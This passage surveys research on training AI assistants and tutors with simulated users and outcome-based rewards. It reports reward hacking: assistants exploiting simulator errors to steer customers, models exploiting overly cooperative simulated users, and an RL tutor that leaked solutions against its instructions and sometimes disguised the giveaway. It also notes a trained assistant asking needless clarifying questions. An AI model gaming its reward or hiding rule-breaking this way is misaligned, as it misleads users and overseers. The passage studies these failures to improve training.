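Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model can still be useful because the assistant can't change the model's errors by talking to the customer. But the assistant can still exploit those errors, since its advice affects what the customer does. Training can teach it to steer customers towards choices whose results the simulator overrates. If the simulator gave the cheap television a 70% chance of playing 3D movies when the real chance was 30%, persuading someone to buy it would appear to be worth 0.40 when its true value was −0.40.

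The first version of the paper describes the system as giving customers ground-truth information about their purchases. The results therefore show what accurate hindsight can do, and a developer would need separate evidence that a less accurate simulator also works. Accurate hindsight is harder to simulate for personal advice, because no one can look up how a friend will respond to a difficult message the way a shop can look up a product's features.

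Using the assistant's own model to predict the consequences of its advice may add little if the prediction only repeats the model's initial assessment. For example, a model that rates a cover letter as excellent will probably also simulate an employer who offers an interview. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem in AI agents by comparing the outcomes they predict for their actions with the actual outcomes.

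The simulated user can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues checked theirs by giving each of 10 scenarios to 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a simulator that was right 80% of the time would still match the majority in all ten about one time in nine. Comparing the simulator with the majority also hides differences between individuals. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users reproduced people's overall ranking of models but were worse at predicting individuals' choices.

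Harder tests give less reassuring results. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) had people and a model choose among three candidate outputs for simulated characters. The people and the model agreed about half the time when the characters were reflecting, compared with about a third expected by chance, and less often when the characters were acting, planning or talking. *OdysSim* (2026) trained a small model to imitate people. That model averaged 64.6 over 23 tests, comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so even strong general models had clear room for improvement.

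A simulated user who ignores the content of advice would be particularly damaging. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that models playing students responded in almost the same way whether or not the feedback addressed their misconception. If simulated customers behaved like this, good and bad explanations would lead to the same decisions, and a rater who saw the outcomes couldn't tell the explanations apart.

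Simulation works better where consequences follow clear rules. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) compared training a model on office tasks, such as scheduling, in real software and in a simulation of it. The model scored 64.7 on tasks involving two applications after training in the simulation, compared with 60.8 after training in the real software. The simulation gave more helpful feedback, such as that a meeting overlapped with lunch, while the real software gave only short error messages.

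Hindsight also doesn't fully protect the rating from flattery, because the evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome. If two assistants lead to the same purchase, the evaluator may still prefer the more flattering one. A developer could reduce this by having the evaluator score only the outcome, but would then lose information about rude or confusing replies.

### Consequences beyond one decision

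The experiments simulate a single decision whose result is soon clear. Many consequences of advice take longer to appear and depend on further choices. For the transplant patient in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a simulation would have to continue until the body began to reject the organ, and it would need an accurate estimate of how likely that was.

The computation needed to simulate every possible future grows quickly with the length of the simulation. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025), which describes a related method for predicting long-term harm, states that it grows with b^d, where b is the number of possible events at each step and d is the number of steps. With three possible events per step, 10 steps lead to about 59,000 futures. The paper suggests discarding unlikely branches early. Sampling a few complete futures also takes less computation, but can miss a rare disaster.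 Even accurate predictions may not change the assistant's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the simulation correctly predicted harm, but the revised reply still gave the user directions.

People can also value the same outcome differently. A customer who needs a television tonight may not mind paying more, while someone on a tight budget would regret it. Liang and colleagues suggest adding individual preferences and attitudes to risk to the simulation. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to build a profile from a user's conversation, simulate that user, and revise the profile wherever the simulated behaviour differs from the real one.

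The published tests of hindsight simulation come mainly from the group that developed it, and no company is publicly known to have trained a widely used assistant this way. A shop would be a sensible place to start because it already records which products customers return. It could compare the simulator's predictions with real returns and stop training when the two began to diverge. For personal advice, a developer would need follow-up surveys to make the same check. CollabLLM, another method that uses simulated users, simulates only the rest of the conversation, so it doesn't have to predict events in the outside world.

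## CollabLLM: rewarding a reply for how the conversation ends

Users often leave out something an assistant needs to know, such as which job a cover letter is for, so the assistant has to guess or ask. Immediate ratings tend to favour guessing, as Meta's thumbs-up data did, because a question gives the user nothing to use yet. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) proposed simulating how the conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewarding the reply for the result. An assistant trained this way asked more questions, wrote less and did slightly better on its tasks, and people rated it higher. In later experiments, the benefit to real users depended heavily on how realistic the simulated users were.

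### The multi-turn-aware reward

Write h for the conversation so far, m for the assistant's next reply, g for the user's goal and f for a possible continuation of the conversation. The multi-turn-aware reward (MR) is the expected value of the whole conversation, given that reply:

MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ], averaged over continuations f

The value of a conversation has three parts:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

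The task score compares the conversation's final product with a reference, for instance by running the finished code against tests. The second part penalises long conversations, measured in tokens (short pieces of text, often words). For the third, a language model scores how well the assistant engages with the user, from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user in the simulated continuations. Its prompt includes the goal and instructions to start with vague requests, mention preferences and make occasional mistakes. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so the program simulates at most two turns ahead. It runs three continuations for each reply and averages their values.

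This method makes credit assignment within a conversation easier. The program compares replies to the same conversation, so the difference in their average values estimates the effect of the reply. The estimate is rough, so training has to average out the noise over many examples. If the code works in half of all continuations, an average over three continuations has a standard error of about 0.29.

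In one coding example, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library. The untrained model wrote the code immediately, but it also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user objected, but the final code was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked about details such as which word-splitter to use and how to handle errors, and its final code passed every test.

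Wu and colleagues scored the two first replies with several rewards. A model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. The task score alone gave both replies zero, because one contained faulty code and the other had no code. The multi-turn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question.

Invented numbers show how this happens, using the researchers' λ of 0.0005 for coding:

| First reply | Continuations with working code | Average tokens | Interactivity | Reward |
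|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code at once | 1 of 3 | 1,600 | 0.2 | 0.33 − 0.80 + 0.2 = −0.27 |
| A question | 2 of 3 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.67 − 0.60 + 0.5 = 0.57 |

Even if the interactivity scores were equal, the question would lead by 0.53, because it makes working code more likely and saves the user from reading a failed attempt.

### One score for imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

The researchers used this reward in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and online reinforcement learning (RL). They built the SFT data one turn at a time:

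1. GPT-4o, as the assistant, writes several replies to the simulated user's request.
2. The program simulates continuations of each reply and calculates its reward.
3. It adds the best reply to the conversation, along with the next simulated turn.
4. It repeats the process until the conversation ends.

This produced 500 conversations of about five turns for each of three tasks. In SFT, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to imitate the chosen replies. The DPO data pairs each rejected reply with the chosen reply to the same message.

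In both cases the model learns from replies that GPT-4o has already written, whereas online training uses the model's own replies. The model answers, the program simulates what would follow, and PPO makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. This takes more computation, because each reply can need six further messages from each side, but it can expose and correct the model's own mistakes. The researchers started PPO from the SFT model and online DPO from the model trained on the stored pairs.

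The three tasks were writing a document, solving a coding problem and solving a hard mathematics problem, each in conversation with a simulated user. The document score was BLEU, which measures how closely the document's wording matches a published article that the simulated user has in mind. The baselines were the model without CollabLLM training and that same model with instructions to ask clarifying questions.

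| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes | Correct mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| DPO on stored pairs | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
| Stored pairs, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

SFT alone barely improved on giving the model a good instruction. Most of the gain came from training that also used rejected or newly generated replies, although PPO slightly lowered the mathematics score.

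SFT still matters as preparation for RL. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models with and without prior SFT in simulated settings such as booking trips and guessing what a user has in mind. Scores levelled off early for models without SFT but kept rising for those with it, ending more than twice as high on some tasks. This is likely because RL can only reward useful questions if the model sometimes asks them.

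Qian and colleagues also found that training collapsed when each turn was rewarded only for its immediate result. In the guessing game, a question that rules out half the possibilities gets no immediate reward. The best method gave every turn in a conversation the same credit, based on a total that counted early successes more than late ones. For the larger model, this method averaged 0.57 across eight settings, compared with 0.51 for a plain total.

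### What CollabLLM gained

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the better baseline, but the starting scores were low. In mathematics, correct answers rose from 25 to 33 out of 200. The gains in code and mathematics are each small enough to be chance, although performance improved on all three tasks. Conversations also became shorter. Rewards without look-ahead did worse on the document task, even when they combined the same three parts, so the simulated continuations helped.

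The paper's largest gain, 46% in interactivity, is less informative. The judge is told to give top marks to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions, and the training reward also included a score for this.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification when it didn't need to. The researchers gave the coding version questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

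In a user study, 201 people recruited online each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. They exchanged at least eight messages with it, then rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10. The share who rated their document "very good" was 56.9% with CollabLLM and 39.3% with the untrained model. The paper's headline figure, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, seems to be this difference of 17.6 percentage points. CollabLLM users took 10.4% less time to finish.

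The advantage over a better baseline was much smaller. Microsoft's own summary of the research, *CollabLLM*, compares the trained model with the best baseline on each measure. The document rating was 0.12 points higher, the interaction rating 0.14 points higher, and people finished 129 seconds sooner. Instructing a model to ask questions therefore achieved much of the training's gain in satisfaction, although people complained that the instructed model kept asking the same things.

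These results are based on satisfaction and time spent, and users rated their own documents. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", so people don't always reward agreement. But someone who has spent half an hour answering an assistant's questions may value the result more because of the effort. Independent readers could have checked whether the documents were better.

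### Users who find out what they want

CollabLLM's simulated users have a complete goal that they withhold, but real users may not yet know what they want. Someone who dislikes a draft and is asked what tone they want may only be able to say "something different". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants for this situation in *DISCOVERLLM*.

The simulated user has a tree of wishes, ordered from general to specific. At the start, the user knows only that a poem should include an animal. The more specific wishes are "a pet" and then "a cat", but the user can't mention either until the assistant has brought it up. Asking "What kind of animal?" doesn't help the user get more specific, but offering one draft about a dog and another about a hawk lets the user realise that they want a pet. Near misses also count a little, since people learn from seeing what they don't want. Claude Sonnet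 4.5 built the trees by taking existing stories, articles and drawings and making their features progressively vaguer.

The reward for each reply is

reward = wishes newly discovered − min(λ × tokens above a limit, 1)

The first part, summed over a conversation, equals the total number of wishes discovered. It gives the assistant credit at every turn without requiring simulations of later turns.

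The researchers again used the reward to select conversations for SFT, build pairs for DPO and, for one model, run RL with GRPO. In creative writing, the untrained Qwen3-8B mostly kept revising a single draft. After SFT, it offered options or questions turn after turn, even when the user was ready for a draft. Adding DPO and then GRPO produced a better balance between the two. The final model's discovery score was 45.2, compared with 39.0 for an untrained model instructed to help users explore. In technical writing, however, the best version of a Llama model scored 49.0, almost the same as the untrained model's 49.1.

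These experiments also cast doubt on interactivity as a reward. In creative writing, the Llama model scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity after SFT and only 33 after SFT and DPO, yet the model trained with both discovered more of what users wanted.

CollabLLM discovered slightly fewer of the users' wishes than its base model on all three tasks, because it mostly asked questions that these users couldn't answer. DiscoverLLM had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on this kind of user. But Kim and colleagues also tested DiscoverLLM with CollabLLM's simulated user, and it still matched or beat the other models.

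A study with 75 people was less conclusive. Of those who wrote with DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the instructed one. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between 84% and 80% is about one person.

Helping people discover what they want also gives an assistant influence over what they end up wanting. The simulation leaves this out because the assistant can uncover only wishes already in the tree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation. An assistant could then offer a few options that are easy to write and let the user mistake one for their own idea. The reward would be the same as for a real discovery.

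### Patient and impatient users

Questions take the user's time, so an assistant should ask only those that are likely to improve the result. A question's value is how much better the result is expected to be with the answer than without it. Suppose a cover letter is equally likely to be for a bank or a start-up, and the right tone scores 1 and the wrong one 0.4. Guessing scores 0.7 on average, so asking adds 0.3. If the employer is 95% likely to be a bank, guessing scores 0.97 on average, and asking adds only 0.03, which hardly justifies the user's time.

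In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) built a training reward on this idea. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user could see the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the missing details it had recovered.

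A patient simulated user answered every question, while an impatient one could stop at any point. If the assistant planned B questions, the chance that the impatient user had stopped by question b was (b/B)^1.5. With eight planned questions, that user would stop after four or fewer about 35% of the time.

When the untrained Qwen3-8B could ask a patient user one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details. After training with patient users, it recovered 78.2%. When neither model could ask questions, the untrained one recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training had improved the questions and not the guessing.

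Training with impatient users showed no clear advantage, even though it should have taught the model to ask its most valuable questions first. When the test users were impatient, the model trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. Both models also stopped too early when they could decide how much to ask.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to recreate photographs, using the untrained model in half the rounds and the model trained with patient users in the other half. Participants wrote their own requests and could stop answering at any time. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Conversations with the trained model also moved the generated image 0.016 closer to the photograph on a similarity scale,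 compared with 0.009 for the untrained model. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but the measure doesn't depend on whether people enjoyed the conversation.

The trained model asked fewer questions without reducing the amount of text. Its questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, and the reward had no penalty for length. People had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they knew what they wanted. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that real users stop once they feel they have said enough, which their random model of impatience didn't capture.

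### How training exploits a cooperative user

All these methods optimise an assistant for simulated users. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, argue that RL trains the assistant to exploit any unrealistic feature of those users. Most simulated users are ordinary assistant models instructed to play a person, and their earlier training makes them too cooperative. A simulated patient lists every relevant symptom, so a medical assistant never learns to draw out what a real patient forgets or hides. A simulated shopper accepts the first reasonable coffee machine because it won't have to use or clean the machine.

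Suppose an assistant helping with a cover letter can ask either "What should it include?" or a specific question with a few options. A simulated user whose instructions contain the full goal answers the broad question in detail, but a real applicant replies "the usual things".

| Question | Good letters with simulated users | Good letters with people |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 40% |
| Specific | 80% | 70% |

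Before training, the assistant asks each question half the time. Its reward is 1 for a good letter and 0 otherwise. With the drift penalty from the first section and β = 0.1, training makes the broad question 2.7 times as likely as the specific one. Success with simulated users, which is all the training reward measures, rises from 85% to 87%, while success with people falls from 55% to 48%.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this pattern in agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with software tools. One agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little. Its training reward rose steadily, but it got worse when other models played the user. Another agent, trained with the same model playing the user but giving more varied replies, did much better with those other models.

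Several comparisons show that simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when something went wrong. They also often rated the agent more favourably, which matters if a developer uses their ratings as a reward.

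The choice of simulated user can also change which people an assistant appears to serve well. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested agents with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

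Simulated users can still be good enough to rank assistants. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers 909 conversations about mathematics and writing, the best simulated users had profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles. Their ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings. But ranking finished assistants is an easier test than training, because an assistant in training keeps changing in whatever way the simulated user rewards.

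### Different simulated users, tested on people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulated user in an assistant's training affects the real people who use the assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant with GRPO, using the same judges and scoring rules, and changed only the model that played the user. Some copies trained with a role-playing model, the usual choice. Another trained with a model that had learned through SFT to imitate the users in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

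In the main test, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is not a detectable gain. The assistant trained with the imitation of real users won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the role-play version.

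Further tests show how a developer could miss the problem. The second column below gives the share of requirements each assistant met on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The other two give the judges' scores out of 100 for conversations with two of the simulated users.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with role-playing user | Score with imitation of real users |
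|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing model, real first message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-playing model with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Imitation of real users | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the role-playing user, all four trained assistants look almost equally good. With the imitation of real users, they are up to 10 points apart and rank in the same order as on WildBench. Testing an assistant with a simulated user it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy way to detect this kind of reward hacking, provided that the simulated user behaves like real people.

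Personas such as "be impatient" helped, but a larger role-playing model did not help significantly. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user. A larger imitation model did help, probably because it learned the variety of real messages better. The benefits were greatest in creative writing, where success depends on following what the user wants, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

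The null result for role-playing doesn't directly contradict the CollabLLM study. CollabLLM also used a role-playing user, but it compared the finished product with a reference, and a simulated user's politeness can't make faulty code pass its tests. Suh and colleagues relied on judges' opinions of the conversation and used a smaller assistant. Still, their result suggests that part of CollabLLM's gain in simulation might disappear with a less cooperative user. The human test again measured which reply people preferred when they read it.

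### Learning to be a difficult user

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, first checked how much unrealistic simulated users distort an agent's success rate. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, 82–84% when leading commercial models played the user, and about 48% when small general-purpose models did. This suggests that a less capable model isn't a good substitute for a less cooperative person.

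The researchers trained their own simulated user in three steps. They first trained it to predict people's next messages in real conversations. They then trained it on data in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, and it learned to write out similar private thoughts before each message. Finally, they used RL to reward realistic, naturally timed behaviour, including 13 patterns that make users difficult, such as gradually changing their requirements or judging the result by a standard they haven't mentioned.

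The team then trained an agent on simulated tasks with MIMESIS as the user. It averaged 29.5 points across eight kinds of task, compared with 26.1 for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Adding a form of coaching raised the average to 31.1. After each reply, a model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and wrote a note on how the agent could have done better. Training then reinforced the words to which a copy of the agent assigned a higher probability when given the note. After training, the agent sees only the conversation.

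MIMESIS improved results with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which were used in training. Suh and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect such gains to carry over to people, but this test did not include any.

A simulated user trained to seem human can have its own flaws. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes training one to write messages that a judge can't tell from a real user's, and warns that the simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the assistant's reward from the simulated user. This worked better than an outside judge and needed much less computing power, but a flaw in the simulator can then distort both the conversation and its score.

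Real people can also be more helpful than simulated ones. When people replaced the simulated user in Qian and colleagues' guessing game, the larger model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The simulated user had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people gave hints. A developer who made every simulated user difficult could train an assistant to ask too many questions of people who would have explained themselves anyway.

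### Where the simulation stops

However realistic the simulated user is, these rewards only cover what happens up to the end of the conversation, or up to an earlier point. CollabLLM scores a document by how closely it resembles an existing article. A cover letter could score well by a similar standard and never lead to an interview. Simulating more turns wouldn't help, because the employer takes no part in the conversation. A developer would have to simulate what happens in the outside world afterward, as hindsight simulation does.

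The rewards also don't measure how the conversation affects the user's abilities. An assistant that asks three good questions and then writes the letter gets the same reward whether the applicant could write the next one alone or has stopped trying. Pranav M R and colleagues argue that good questions should make people's own knowledge and judgement more valuable in the long term, but their study measured only the images and the effort of making them.

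Following the same participants for longer wouldn't always have been possible. In the CollabLLM study, people who wrote a personal statement could make up the person it described to protect their privacy, so the researchers would have had no application result to check.

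## AI tutors: rewarding what students can do afterwards

Schools routinely give exams, which can supply the kind of result the CollabLLM study lacked. A student who has worked with an AI tutor can take an exam later without it, and a marker who never saw the conversation can grade the answers, so the tutor can't raise the mark by flattering the student. Short-term satisfaction and long-term learning also conflict directly in teaching, because a student who asks for the answer may be satisfied with getting it but no better at the next problem. In several experiments, chatbots that gave answers freely improved people's work while available but worsened it afterwards. Researchers have since trained AI tutors to withhold answers, but they tested the two best-documented methods only on simulated students.

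### Practice and exam scores in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two chatbots with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem resembled a practice problem.

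The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4 with a short instruction to help the student solve the problem. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but also had the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution.

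The table gives average scores out of 100, based on estimates in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. The estimates are adjusted for students' previous grades and for differences among teachers and among graders.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. In the simpler comparison that the researchers had preregistered, exam scores fell by 3.5 points instead of 5.4, which was still statistically significant. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its students did about as well on the exam as those who had worked from books. A developer who rewarded a tutor for practice scores would therefore prefer either chatbot to the textbook, even though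 neither improved exam scores.

Students' own impressions were no better a guide. The GPT Base group rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the textbook group rated theirs. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better in the exam, but they hadn't. These results look like an example of the false sense of competence that Denton and colleagues warn AI help can create.

The most likely reason for the lower exam scores is that students copied answers from GPT Base during practice. GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. On problems where it often reasoned wrongly, its users got lower practice scores but did no worse than usual on the matching exam problems. If they had been studying the faulty reasoning, it should have misled them in the exam too. The most common opening message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. Students using GPT Tutor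 gradually changed their approach, and by the fourth session they most often opened with their own attempt. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so copying from them would raise practice scores even more.

AI can help students learn. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates, who learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their rooms as from their usual class. In another randomised experiment, undergraduates who could use ordinary AI tools while studying an unfamiliar topic did better on an unaided test, and the gain lasted at least a week. The effect seems to depend largely on whether people use the assistant to understand the material or to avoid having to understand it.

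### Adults who lost their assistant

Adults also need to learn while they work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

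The chatbot group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. They also reported learning more, so people can sometimes tell how much they have learned, although the students in Turkey could not.

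Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the chatbot. Seven developers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as much as the group without AI. Four who let the chatbot write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly had it check or repair their code, averaged 24% and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the gaps in scores and speed may partly reflect differences between the developers themselves.

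*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online experiments. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers cost them money.

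| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, better controls | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could help weak participants reach three. In the second experiment, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to 0.20 SD, about the same as in the Turkish school, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

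In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The hint group did about as well as people who had never had AI. The two groups of AI users had started with similar scores, but again they had chosen for themselves how to use the assistant.

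The people who used AI had missed some practice, and some may have been less willing to make an effort. They probably hadn't lost any skill, since ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might disappear by the next morning or build up over months of daily use.

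### Scoring a reply by the student's next answer

GPT Tutor held back because its prompt told it to. Training a tutor to teach requires a reward that reflects learning, and the quickest sign of learning is whether the student gets the next step right. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) built a reward from a prediction of whether the student would get that step right.

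They started from MathDial, a collection of conversations in which people acted as tutors and GPT-3.5 played students who had made a mistake. At each turn they gathered four possible tutor replies: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o and two from smaller Llama models. Each reply then received a score:

s = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

Here y is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, as predicted by LLMKT, a model trained on tutoring conversations. r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching on a scale of 1 to 10, rescaled to 0 to 1. The rating is based on whether the reply is accurate, identifies the mistake, gives a useful hint, encourages the student and withholds the final answer. The researchers set λ to 0.5.

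When two replies to the same turn differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply y⁺ and the other the rejected reply y⁻. This gave 9,662 training pairs. A small Llama model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's replies through SFT, and then trained on the pairs with DPO, which minimises

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

This is the reward model's loss from the first section, except that a reply's score is now how much more likely the tutor is to write it than the frozen copy π_ref is.

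In one conversation, a student was working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o explained that half a dozen cost $25 and brought a profit of $5, then asked for the total. The trained tutor asked only, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" LLMKT predicted a 59% chance that the student would answer GPT-4o's question correctly and an 84% chance for the trained tutor's question. Both replies scored 10 for teaching, so their combined scores were about 0.80 and 0.92.

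| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | Teaching score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 45% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.4 |
| Llama after imitating GPT-4o | 47% | 8.9 |
| Llama after DPO | 65% | 9.4 |

The strawberry example also shows the weakness of the reward. A tutor can make a correct answer more likely by explaining well or by asking an easier question, such as 50 divided by 2, which is not what the student was struggling with. Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but the reward is no higher when the student, rather than the tutor, puts the steps together.

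The same predictor also provided both the training reward and the main result, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. Two university students compared 50 sets of replies and preferred the trained tutor's, which they thought were more likely to lead to a correct answer. But their rankings for correctness barely agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06) or with LLMKT's (0.08). Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation.

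### Rewarding the whole tutoring session

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) moved the reward to the end of the conversation. A tutor built on Qwen2.5-7B talks for up to 16 turns with a simulated student, played by Llama-3.1-8B, about a maths problem that the student usually gets wrong. The student then attempts the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts is the solving reward, r_sol.

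A judge model also reads the conversation with two questions in mind: did the tutor give the solution away, and was it helpful? It answers each question twice. The teaching reward, r_ped, is 1 if all four verdicts are favourable and 0 otherwise. The total is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

so a rejected conversation loses λ and an accepted one loses nothing. Suppose that a student who has been told the answer succeeds in 90% of attempts, and one who has had only hints succeeds in 60%. Telling earns 0.9 − λ and hinting earns 0.6, so the tutor does better by hinting once λ exceeds 0.3.

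The penalty is the same for a small leak as for a complete one, so a tutor whose conversation will be rejected anyway gets the most reward by revealing everything. The researchers also tried a "hard" version that avoids this by giving every rejected conversation a reward of −λ, however well the student does.

The researchers trained the tutors with GRPO on 10,000 problems, with eight conversations per problem, and gave all the tutor's replies in a conversation the same credit. They then tested the tutors on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family to detect leaks. The second column shows how many percentage points the student's success rate rose after the conversation.

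| Tutor | Rise in success rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| RL, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| RL, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| RL, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| RL, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| RL, hard version, λ = 1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| SFT on accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

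Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution away in nine conversations out of ten, although its prompt told it not to. Sometimes it asked the student to finish the last sum, which disguised the giveaway. With a penalty of λ = 0.75, it gave the solution away about a third as often as before training and helped the student more than twice as much. A larger penalty did not always reduce giveaways further, as a run with λ = 1 had more of them (18.4%) than the run with λ = 0.75.

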